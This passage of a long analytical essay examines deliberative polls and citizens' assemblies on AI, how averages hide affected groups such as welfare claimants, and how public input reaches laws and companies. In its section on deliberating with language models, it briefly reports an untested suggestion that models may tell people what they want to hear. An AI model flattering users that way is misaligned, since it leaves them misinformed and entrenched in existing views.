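Organisers can solve this by recruiting disproportionately many people from the affected group, then giving each of them less weight in the national result. They would need about 385 members of the group to reduce its margin of error to 5 points. Ordinary random sampling would need more than 1,900 participants to include that many.

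### Whether advantaged members dominate

Pooling many polls gives a more precise answer, at least for broad groups. Researchers who work on deliberative polling have tested whether discussion draws people towards the views of men, the better educated and the better off. They used 21 polls on subjects from foreign policy to health care, mostly in the United States and Britain, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. For each of the 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they checked whether average opinion moved towards the initial views of the group's advantaged members.

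It did so slightly less than half the time, whether they defined advantage by gender, education, income or all three together. The average movement in either direction was at most 1.5 percent of the scale, even though the average participant's answer moved by about a fifth of the scale. The groups usually did not become more extreme. Their members' opinions became more alike in about 60 percent of cases, but the average effect was very small.

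Advantaged and disadvantaged members also moved towards each other, and for gender, education and income the advantaged moved slightly further. This is the best evidence that deliberation can narrow differences between social positions without the disadvantaged simply deferring to the advantaged. But as in the Meta forum, some of the narrowing is probably due to chance.

The researchers also split each sample in the middle, into more and less educated people or richer and poorer people. The poorer half of a country includes many people with secure jobs, so the result is little evidence about a small group such as welfare claimants. The result also may not apply to other kinds of discussion. In deliberative polls, organizers assign people to groups at random, discourage shows of hands and don't ask for a consensus, so participants have less reason to side with an emerging majority.

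### What makes people change their minds

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment inside a deliberative poll to find out which part of the process matters (*Disaggregating deliberation's effects*). They brought 133 people from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, together for a weekend to consider whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax from new commercial developments. Everyone received briefing materials on both issues. In the first session, a random half of the groups discussed the airport and the other half discussed the tax. Everyone then completed a survey before the groups swapped issues, so each half served as a control group for the other.

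People who had formally discussed the tax changed their views on it considerably, while those who had only read about it, or perhaps chatted about it with other participants, did not. The formal discussions changed views on the airport much less. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, the region's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation has more effect on less familiar issues.

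If so, deliberation may now change opinions about AI less than it did in Norway in 2022, before ChatGPT. It may also change people's views on AI and jobs, which they have heard a lot about, less than their views on who should be liable when an algorithm wrongly rejects a tenant. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one event and two issues.

Each session in New Haven included both group discussion and questions to experts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The difference matters for imagined positions because experts and other participants may correct different mistakes. An economist on a panel may be able to correct a claims handler's mistaken belief about the job market, but a shareholder who wrongly assumes that a monthly payment would make up for losing a job is more likely to learn otherwise from a claims handler.

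*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people express during a discussion strongly predicts how their group's opinion shifts afterwards, especially when they justify it well. Whether an argument was new made no such difference. This suggests that people respond to reasons, though speakers may also be voicing what the group was already coming to believe. If well-argued statements have more influence, someone who has never had to defend a view in public could be at a disadvantage, even if they know more about life on benefits than anyone else in the group.

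No published account of these AI polls reports a direct test of whether participants came to understand people in other positions. Organisers could add one by asking non-claimants to predict claimants' answers, as Dong and colleagues did in their survey, both before and after the event. If the average error of 4.2 points fell more among participants than among controls, deliberation would have reduced perspective error. Asking everyone before and after for their percentage chance of losing their job to AI would show whether deliberation also changed their imagined position.

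Such a test would need groups in which people in different positions meet. With random assignment, if a fifth of participants are claimants, about one in nine groups of ten will have no claimant. If only one in twenty participants is affected, 60 percent of groups that size will have no affected people. The organisers could turn this into an experiment by randomly choosing which groups include affected people and having every group hear the same experts.

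### Deliberating with a language model

Language models can supply arguments for much less money than a weekend of discussion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether talking to a model changes opinions in the same way as such a weekend. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the American part of Meta's chatbot forum. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six models from 2025, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, and then rated them again. A randomly chosen three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel.

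The conversations averaged about ten minutes, but 44 percent of people who discussed the topic said the model had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This pattern didn't appear among people who had talked about travel, so just talking to a chatbot can't explain it. The six models had very similar effects.

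The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls, but hardly changed (+0.03) after the conversations with a model. Individual opinions became slightly more alike in the polls and slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Someone who looked only at average opinion could miss this difference and conclude that a model is a good substitute for deliberation.

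Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may tell people what they want to hear. A simpler explanation is that people who talk to a model don't meet anyone from the other party. Other differences between the two settings include the length of the discussion, the year and how the researchers recruited people. Political parties are not economic positions, so deliberation might affect the gap between claims handlers and shareholders differently. The Future of Life Foundation, the Institute for Humane Studies, the Cosmos Institute and FIRE, a free-speech foundation, supported the work.

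The effect of using AI in a deliberative poll depends on what the AI does. Stanford's software manages the speakers and the agenda, while participants still listen to each other and to human experts. At least two of the four polls in the comparison used it, and party differences shrank on average across the four, so automated moderation doesn't seem to prevent people from moving closer together in their views.

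A model that briefs each participant privately would be more like the one in the experiment. The shareholder could hear that AI shares are a sound investment and the claims handler that insurance jobs are disappearing, leaving both as sure of their imagined positions as before. To test this, organisers could randomly assign some participants to question a model and others to question a panel of experts, then compare the gaps between groups as well as the averages.

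Using AI to run the discussions may also affect who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment, warns of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are open to such discussions and people who are not. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise expects any democratic gains from such technology to be uneven unless organisers do more, for example to protect minority voices. In a poll about AI, the people who stay away could be those who expect to lose most from AI. Organisers can check this by comparing how people who accept the invitation and people who decline it answered the poll's opening survey.

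## What citizens' assemblies on AI show

A citizens' assembly is usually smaller than a deliberative poll and takes longer. The organisers choose its members by lottery to match the population. The members learn about a subject, discuss it and agree on joint recommendations. Organisers often call a small assembly a citizens' jury. The assemblies on AI described below had about 20 to 60 members, and most met repeatedly over several weeks or months.

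The extra time gives a claims handler and a shareholder more of a chance to learn from each other, but the format makes it harder to find out whether they did. If eight members of a 40-person assembly belong to an affected group, one of them changing their mind moves the group's support by 12.5 percentage points. Many organisers also publish only the agreed text, which doesn't show what each member thought at the start or how much they conceded.

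### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of the 734 people who completed a survey about AI, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. A weighted lottery then favoured volunteers whose age, sex, education or political leaning was underrepresented.

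| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Politically left (0–3 out of 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Politically right (8–10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The lottery more than corrected for the volunteers' higher level of education and partly corrected for the shortage of people on the political right. Members' ages were well spread, with 20 percent under 30 and 22.5 percent aged 60 or over. The selection criteria did not include attitude to AI, income or employment. In the survey, 37 percent of respondents felt positive about AI's effect on society, 31 percent negative and 30 percent neutral. Very few assembly members were unemployed, and most said their household had enough money or more than enough.

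The main speaker was Marcel Salathé, who explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs and what Switzerland was doing. Members also questioned two national politicians and heard from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. The members sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues, then reduced these to five. Five working groups, averaging about eight people, each set objectives for one of them. On the last day the members drafted proposals, voted where they had to choose between them and edited the wording together on a large screen.

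The assembly's 20 proposals differ somewhat from the survey respondents' priorities. Respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and 68 percent chose data protection, 41 percent ethical guidelines and transparency, and 40 percent the prevention of uncontrolled AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. Preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9 percent of all choices, or about 17 percent of respondents. The assembly nonetheless made work one of its five issues and proposed a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. It made no proposal specifically about uncontrolled AI, though its preamble calls for limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own.

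This doesn't show that discussion made members care more about workers. In the survey, 59 percent of respondents were already very or extremely concerned about job losses, and a list of five issues can include concerns that a choice of two leaves out. The members were also a small and unusual part of the sample. Since they had all completed the survey, the organisers could have compared each member's answers before and after the discussion. The 39 members who answered an exit survey reported a more favourable view of AI on average, a statistically significant change, but the main report doesn't break this down by job or income.

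### An Irish jury on health care

*IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes how 24 people met between September and December 2024 to discuss a narrower question, whether Ireland should use more AI in health care. IPPOSI, an Irish platform that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, ran the jury. After six online sessions with expert witnesses, the jurors spent a weekend together drafting recommendations. They approved 19 that weekend and six more in an online vote.

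Jurors rated each recommendation on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80 percent of them chose one of the first three answers. With all 24 voting, it needed 20 such votes. So if an affected group had four members on the jury, a recommendation could pass even if all four loathed it, but five members could block it.

The jury wanted a statutory regulator to license health AI and punish breaches, and a separate commissioner to handle complaints, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. The jury also supported early use of low-risk tools under human supervision to ease the pressure on health care, according to Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025). The process included a minority report, according to iheed's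 *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). Such reports help preserve opinions that an 80 percent rule would hide. The German parliament's first citizens' assembly, on food, also recorded two minority votes, according to an evaluation published by the Bundestag.

### Measuring members' opinions

A few assemblies have measured members' opinions before and after their discussions. In early 2024, 60 Belgians spent three weekends discussing AI's future in Europe and answered the same questionnaire at the start and end. Missions Publiques, one of the organisers, published the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, while trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. But agreement that AI would have a major impact on the respondent's own professional life stayed at 4.4.

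Members therefore seem to have become less afraid for jobs in general without expecting AI to affect their own work any less. They may have corrected a mistake, or adopted the optimism of the academics, officials and business people who spoke to them. There was no control group, and averages can't show whether the people in the most exposed jobs changed their minds too. Members of a British People's Panel on AI also became more hopeful as they learned about the limits of current systems, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*.

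More detailed measurement is possible even in a small group. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports a deliberation on five statements that had divided opinion online. For each statement, it gives the average opinion before and after, the share of participants who changed their minds and how widely opinions were spread. An assembly could report the same measures and also record each member's job, income and expected position in an AI economy. The published results from the Swiss, Irish and Belgian assemblies described here don't compare members' opinions by economic position.

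### Who accepts the invitation

Only 2.5 percent of the people invited in Switzerland volunteered for all four days. Suppose half the public welcomes AI and half distrusts it, but those who welcome it are twice as likely to volunteer. Then two-thirds of the volunteers will welcome it, as will about 27 of 40 assembly members chosen from them at random. Matching members to the population by age, sex and education corrects this imbalance only to the extent that those traits predict attitudes to AI.

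The Irish jury was more exposed to this problem because it recruited through open applications instead of random letters. Irish Examiner's *Public urged to apply for Citizen's Jury to make AI recommendations* appealed to people "with an interest in AI and healthcare" and featured a patient advocate whose cancer treatment AI had helped to plan. An independent lottery then picked jurors from 371 applications to match the census on gender, age, location, ethnicity and education. It did not match them on health or comfort with technology, although Research Ireland's *Creating a learning health system*, about another jury project, predicts that attitudes to health AI will vary with personal circumstances.

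People who already work with technology may be especially willing to take part. Schild interviewed three members of a German citizens' council on AI, one of whom was researching uses of AI at a company. A survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* found that willingness to join a deliberation depends on political interest and on how much people enjoy thinking hard. Organisers could measure both in an opening survey and use the results in the selection lottery.

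The usual safeguard is to combine a weighted lottery with practical help. The Belgian organisers sent half of their 16,200 letters to people in less favourable economic and social circumstances, because they are less inclined to join citizens' panels. The organisers paid members €320, arranged child care and offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away. All 60 members came at the start, and only three dropped out. Ten had no education beyond lower secondary school, fairly close to the target of about 13. The Swiss figures also show that a lottery can correct an imbalance in education. However, neither case shows that the members held the same opinions as people of their age and education who stayed at home.

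### Who speaks

A member who rarely speaks has little influence on a text that the group writes together. In Switzerland, members agreed on rules about listening and sharing speaking time, and did a "power walk", an exercise to make them aware of inequalities in the discussion. Participants in a power walk usually take on a role, such as a company director or an unemployed parent, and step forward whenever a statement applies to that person. The Belgian panel used experienced facilitators and let everyone speak their own language.

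The evidence that these measures work comes mainly from members' own ratings. The Swiss members rated respect at 10.1 out of 11 on average, but a group of 39 could produce that average even if one person gave the lowest score. In Belgium, one man agreed with a message about human control of AI but abstained because he felt he had barely been able to take part in the debate. Without the recorded abstention, readers of the published text would not have known he felt this way.

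The pooled deliberative polls found little sign that advantaged participants dominate, but nobody in those polls had to agree on anything. In an assembly, a member who is used to writing reports could have more influence on the final wording than on anyone's private opinion. Researchers could check this by measuring how much each person speaks and tracing whose suggestions reach the final text. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, had the kind of material such a study would need, with before-and-after surveys and 24 hours of transcripts from a jury in Brussels on AI and electricity.

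### Who chooses the question and the experts

About 20 residents on the Brussels jury considered a hypothetical AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. They ranked types of household by priority and wrote conditions for the system. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concluded that the format encouraged people to contribute their own experience but narrowed the problem they could discuss. For example, someone who depends on an electric medical device might have wanted to talk about preventing the shortage, or about whether AI should make such decisions at all.

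The German council is a similar example. The University of Tübingen's *“AI and Freedom” citizens’ council* gives the central question as how scientists and society can work together to shape AI research. In Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research*, Patrick Klügel of the project team is surprised that members did not focus more on regulation. They may well have focused less on it because the question was about research.

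In Switzerland, the main speaker was co-director of the centre that organised the assembly. One of the proposals calls for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. That doesn't prove that the organisers influenced the result. The members might have made this proposal anyway, since 57 percent of survey respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who have just learned about a subject from an expert will find it hard to notice what the expert left out.

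Organisers try to limit their own influence with independent facilitators and oversight panels. The Irish jury had an oversight panel with experts in health care, digital policy, ethics and patient advocacy, although IPPOSI's members helped to shape the topics. An IPPOSI representative told RTÉ that many people living with chronic and rare diseases saw potential in AI. The Belgian organisers went further and let the members choose the themes, while experts responded to the points members raised. Members chose to discuss work and asked who in particular AI would affect. This is evidence that members can set much of an agenda themselves, but not that they would have reached different conclusions if someone else had set it.

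In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues for an assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its organiser would still have to choose speakers. The Swiss and Belgian organisers list researchers, politicians, officials and people from business or civil society as speakers, and the Irish witnesses included patient advocates. None of these accounts mentions a witness who had lost a job or been wrongly refused a service because of AI. A better test would be to give two similar assemblies the same question and general briefing, then randomly choose which one also hears from such witnesses.

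### Impartial agreement or loose wording

When people in different positions agree on a recommendation, they may have set their own interests aside. One Belgian member, quoted in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, was encouraged that everyone had thought of under-represented groups as well as themselves. But people can also agree because the wording leaves out whatever they would disagree about.

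Suppose an assembly has 20 workers who would accept a levy on AI of up to 30 percent and 20 shareholders who would accept up to 5 percent. All 40 can vote for "a levy on AI", but only the workers would accept a levy of 10 percent. One way to check whether a vote hides this kind of disagreement is to ask who would gain from the proposal and who would pay.

| Proposal | Who would gain | Who would pay | What it leaves open |
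|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on providers that cause lasting job losses (Switzerland) | people who lose work, if they receive the money | AI providers, and probably their shareholders and customers | rate, use of the money, what counts as a lasting loss |
| Lasting funds for AI research (Switzerland) | researchers, and the public if the research is useful | taxpayers | amount, and what the state would spend less on |
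| Regulator for health AI (Ireland) | patients whom it protects from bad tools | taxpayers, developers, and patients who wait longer for good tools | how much safety justifies how much delay |

The levy is the best evidence of impartial reasoning, since it names a payer and most members were neither unemployed nor short of money. Yet many had jobs and could imagine losing them, so they might also have supported the levy as insurance for themselves. It is unclear whether a "provider" is the company that develops the AI or the one that replaces its staff with it. A shareholder in an insurance company and a shareholder in an AI company could therefore both vote for the levy, each expecting the other's company to pay.

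The research proposal is easier for everyone to accept because it spreads an unspecified cost across all taxpayers, so agreement on it is weak evidence of how members would weigh their own position against other people's. The Irish regulator has clearer powers, but almost any juror could be a patient, a taxpayer and someone on a waiting list, so their interests differ less than those of a claims handler and a shareholder. The conflict is sharper, though less obvious, in the jury's principle that AI should never replace humans. This principle protects health workers' jobs and might reassure patients who have a doctor, but a patient who can't get an appointment might prefer an AI system to nobody.

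The Belgian panel's recorded objections give some support to the suspicion about wording. Almost all of its messages passed nearly unanimously. One of the few objections was to a message about who should pay for AI's environmental effects. The message said that polluters should, and a member argued that this would mostly punish research and development, and asked whether the polluter was the developer or the user. This is only one case, and other objections had nothing to do with cost. For example, one was that members knew too little about the economic system to make recommendations about it.

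Researchers could test the two explanations by turning each recommendation into several specific versions. For a levy, members would vote privately on rates of 2, 10 and 30 percent, with each version stating who would pay and how the money would be used. If support fell equally among workers and shareholders as the rate rose, the original agreement was probably real, but if it fell only among shareholders, vague wording had hidden an effect of social position. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which draws on data from an online British citizens' assembly, suggests that researchers may also be able to measure how ambiguous the recommendations are.

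### Extra seats for an affected group

In a purely random draw, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population has a 13 percent chance of getting no seat in an assembly of 40, and a 29 percent chance in a jury of 24. Organisers can prevent this by reserving seats for an affected group or giving it more seats than its share of the population. Non-claimants in the welfare studies overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI decisions, so organisers of an assembly on automated welfare would have good reason to include several claimants.

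The Belgian panel gave young people extra seats, reserving a third of its places for those aged 16 to 25, because many were about to vote in a European election for the first time and younger children have no political voice. Of the 60 members, 23 were aged 16 to 24. But a 20-year-old who speaks for 10-year-olds is still imagining someone else's position, and can make the same perspective errors as any other adult.

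Interest in better representation for disadvantaged people is growing. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) presents a policy brief that urges the European Union to consider how several kinds of disadvantage combine in one person's life. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public assemblies, wants everyone affected by community decisions about AI to inform those decisions.

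The main objection to extra seats is that they abandon equal representation. An assembly chosen by lot has authority partly because every resident has a similar chance of a seat and every member has one vote. If claimants get four times their share of the seats, they also get four times their share of the votes. Under a rule like Ireland's, a single extra seat can give a minority a veto, because five opponents on a 24-person jury can block a proposal that four could not. Organisers would also have to decide who counts as affected, since a levy on AI affects the shareholders who pay it as well as the workers it is meant to help.

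One compromise is to give the group extra seats but not extra voting power. If it makes up 5 percent of the population and has eight of 40 seats, its eight members could share two votes while the other 32 members share 38. The group would then have 5 percent of the vote but make up 20 percent of the people in the room. This works for a private ballot on finished proposals, but it can't cancel the group's influence on what the others think or how they word a proposal, and that influence is the reason for inviting the group.

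## What happens when these preferences are used to govern AI

Public preferences about AI reach governments and companies by several routes. Politicians cite polls, companies hold forums about their products, assemblies advise parliaments, and AI developers use public input to decide how a model should behave. Governments and companies are free to ignore this input, and there are few documented cases in which it changed a rule.

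### Polls as political arguments

The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District?* (2026) found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in a competitive congressional district supported the same 98 policies on subjects including AI. The programme, based at the University of Maryland, polls people mostly about bills before Congress and shares the results with officials. It chose these policies because earlier surveys had found bipartisan support for them, so the agreement is weak evidence about bills in general. Respondents estimated that federal elected officials' decisions match the ones most Americans would make only 32 percent of the time. The programme's director, Steven Kull, lists the risks of AI among the issues Congress has failed to resolve, so these polls do not yet seem to have changed federal law.

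In June 2026, James Geoghegan, vice-chair of the Irish parliament's committee on AI, used young people's expectations to argue for a citizens' assembly on AI. In *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from his party, Fine Gael, he cites a youth council report that found teenagers as young as 13 worried about AI and job prospects. He calls their concerns justified because AI could affect up to 40 percent of Irish jobs, but adds that nobody knows yet whether the overall effect will be good or bad. If that is unknown, the 40 percent figure can't show whether a teenager who expects to lose out is making a placement error. The committee had first recommended an assembly six months earlier, so the teenagers' answers probably strengthened the proposal rather than prompted it.

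### Ireland's proposed assembly

That first recommendation was one of 85 in the committee's interim report of December 2025, summarised in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee had held hearings in five different months, according to RTÉ. The committee also wanted a guarantee that AI systems would not filter out the voices of marginalised groups, and annual reports from public bodies on any inequalities they found when using AI. Its second interim report, of 9 June 2026, recommended the assembly again.

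The government has since acted on AI in other ways. In October 2026 the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, planned to set up and chair a cabinet committee on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). The next day, The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026) reported that he had announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace and urged critics to focus on the positives. Civil servants who expect to lose their jobs may find it harder to say so at the forum because he has already ruled out displacement. The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026) reported that Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly in November, which was eleven months after the first recommendation.

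Even if the assembly meets, the government may take a long time to respond to it. By May 2024, three of the four earlier assemblies that the Irish government had promised were complete. Departments were still drafting detailed responses to two of them, and a parliamentary committee was about to start examining the report of the third, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). Irish assemblies have sometimes led to major changes, such as the end of the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, but voters made that decision in a referendum.

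### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held its deliberative poll on the act's proposals in October 2025, the same month that Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to replace them. Delays and a court order kept the act from ever taking effect (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*; Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

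| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the AI Act, which is due to take effect in February 2026 |
| August 2025 | Colorado delays it until 30 June 2026 |
| October 2025 | Stanford holds its deliberative poll, and Polis convenes the working group |
| March 2026 | The working group proposes a replacement |
| April 2026 | The AI company xAI sues, and a federal court temporarily blocks enforcement |
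| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs the replacement, 13 days after its introduction |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement takes effect |

The working group had 19 voting members, none of them lawmakers or lobbyists (The Gazette, 2025). It met in private, and its business and technology members often disagreed with those from civil-rights and labour groups (TSS Colorado, *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, 2026). One member, the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, was particularly pleased that the proposal gave individuals no new right to sue. The group agreed unanimously, and the legislature passed the resulting bill 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

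Colorado's replacement law is much narrower than the original. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that lawmakers removed the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Organisations still have to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), people who get an unfavourable decision are entitled to a plain explanation within 30 days, and can correct false data and ask for human review. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) notes that the act also covers public benefits, unlike similar rules in California. If an algorithm refuses a Coloradan a benefit, they could therefore ask for a person to reconsider the claim, an option that claimants may want and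 non-claimants may overlook.

There seems to be no public evidence that the deliberative poll influenced any of this. TSS Colorado attributes the agreement to the working group's negotiations over liability, appeals and definitions. The bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time. Members of the working group could have read the poll's results without mentioning them. Either way, the poll's participants had discussed a law that the state never applied, and a small group of organised interests negotiated its replacement.

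There is also better evidence that organised interests influence the detailed rules. The attorney general's office published revised draft rules in October 2026, after receiving comments in September. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the new draft included several constructive revisions in response to those comments. The Chamber still wanted at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and two other consumer groups also submitted comments, and EPIC testified for stronger rules at the public hearing. People who can read a draft regulation and propose different wording have an advantage over the 52 Coloradans in the deliberative poll, who gave their opinion once.

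### What companies did with public input

Meta held its forum on chatbots in October 2023. Almost two years later, Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, cited news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that a small group often sets such rules in private. The article doesn't name any product rule that changed because of Meta's forums, although Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that worked with Meta on them and would have good reason to mention such a change.

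According to Siu, the later forum on AI agents was meant to show the six participating companies what users want, help them earn users' trust and support common industry standards. A company can gain trust by holding a forum even if it changes nothing afterwards. People could easily check whether the companies had changed anything if each one published the proposals that participants supported, what its product did before the forum and does now, and a reason for every proposal it rejected.

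Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, a written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had also added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this work. This is a documented change to a product that concerns an affected group, but Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to adopt.

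### How an average hides an affected group

Suppose a government surveys people about whether they would accept AI decisions on welfare claims, and a fifth of the sample are claimants. On a scale from 0 to 100, non-claimants average 53 and claimants average 47.1. The 5.9-point gap is the same size as the one in the American welfare study. The overall average is 0.8 × 53 + 0.2 × 47.1 = 51.8, much closer to the non-claimants' average. An official who treats anything above 50 as approval would conclude that the public accepts the system, although the people who depend on welfare lean against it.

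The average differs from the majority's score by the gap between the groups multiplied by the minority's share of the sample. If claimants made up 5 percent of the sample, the average would be 0.3 points below the majority's score and 5.6 points above the claimants' score. A larger sample would make the average more precise but would not move it closer to the claimants' view.

Summaries of written comments can have the same effect. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI tool might put these under a general heading such as "community impact" or leave them out. Readers of the summary wouldn't know to ask about these concerns, whereas readers of the survey could at least ask for the claimants' score.

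Averages across countries can hide even more. In their seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (the researchers behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) had 14,239 people choose between pairs of proposed rules for AI. Overall, people chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. They also preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones, but these differences were only about a quarter as large. The results for each country look less uniform:

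| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | safety | companies, slightly | international |
| China | no significant preference | government | national |
| Germany | safety | government | international |
| India | safety, modestly | no significant preference | international |
| South Africa | safety | no significant preference | international |
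| United Kingdom | safety | government | international |
| United States | safety | government | no clear preference |

Of the seven countries, only Germany and the United Kingdom share all three preferences found in the pooled result. A global regime designed around that result would therefore fully match the preferences of only those two, though most of the seven share the preference for safety.

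People with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job put less weight on safety than everyone else, and more on having governments rather than companies in charge. The comparison was exploratory, and both groups favored the same side on these issues but differed in how strongly. Still, politicians and officials mostly belong to the first group, so they could easily underestimate how much safety matters to other people.

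An average can also combine answers that mean different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed descriptions by 1,500 people in 75 countries of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent. But the people who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it required. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. A model that always sided with experts would satisfy the second group but might frustrate the third. Participants also disagreed about whether a model should seem human and how strict its safety restrictions should be.

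The answers came from English-speaking online workers and averaged about 40 words, so someone who didn't mention a value may still care about it. Two people who classified the same answers independently agreed only moderately. Some of the apparent diversity may therefore come from what happened to be on people's minds or how the researchers sorted the answers.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale are nonetheless right to worry about how developers use such preferences. In a common training method, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If half the people want a humanlike chatbot and half want the opposite, a single score may lead to a compromise that neither half likes. A comparison also doesn't show whether someone chose the answer they would like to receive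 or the one they thought best for the public, so the developer can't tell how much weight that person gave their own position.

### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to publish results by group. In the welfare example, the government would report 53 and 47.1 alongside 51.8, so everyone could see the disagreement. This requires more interviews, since each group needs a large enough sample. It also creates false alarms. If a pollster compares 20 pairs of groups that don't differ, on average one comparison will look statistically significant by chance. Results for very small groups can also reveal what individuals said. And officials can still ignore any gap they see.

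A government could instead give the affected group more weight. If claimants had half the total weight, the average would fall to 50.05, just above the midpoint, even though each claimant would count four times as much as each non-claimant. Claimants would need more than 51 percent of the total weight to change the result. Someone would have to choose and defend that number, and taxpayers or people waiting for other services could reasonably ask for extra weight too. The average would also be less precise, because a survey of 200 claimants and 800 non-claimants, with half the weight on each group, is only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 640 people. Giving claimants extra seats in a citizens' assembly raises the same problem of unequal votes.

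Separate consent is the most demanding option because the government could use AI only if both groups scored above 50. In this example, it could not go ahead. That protects claimants from a majority that misunderstands them, but it also keeps the existing system in place, including its long waits. Claimants who would accept more errors for a faster decision lose out because the average claimant would not.

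Requiring every group's consent would also keep the five-group country on whichever policy it started with. Replacing fast deployment with shared deployment would make the top two groups poorer, and the reverse would make the other three poorer. Opposing interests can sometimes agree unanimously, as they did in Colorado's working group, but the law they agreed on lacked many of the protections in the original.

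Publishing results by group is the simplest of these remedies and should usually come first, because nobody can sensibly choose a weight or grant a veto without knowing how much the groups differ. Giving a group extra weight is easier to justify when it bears most of the harm, and requiring its separate consent is easier to justify when the harm is severe and hard to reverse.

### Whether to remove position at all

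Reporting results by group, giving some groups extra weight and requiring separate consent all make people's positions more visible, whereas a veil of ignorance hides them. People who favour hiding them argue that public rules need reasons acceptable from every place in society, because a law also binds those who voted against it. If a shareholder supports fast deployment only because AI shares will rise, that is no reason for a claims handler who loses their job as a result to accept the policy, and a vote between the two would show only which position is more common.

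However, whoever judges what is acceptable from every social position can misjudge positions other than their own, as non-claimants misjudged claimants. People who reason impartially can also reach different conclusions, as Rawls and Harsanyi did.

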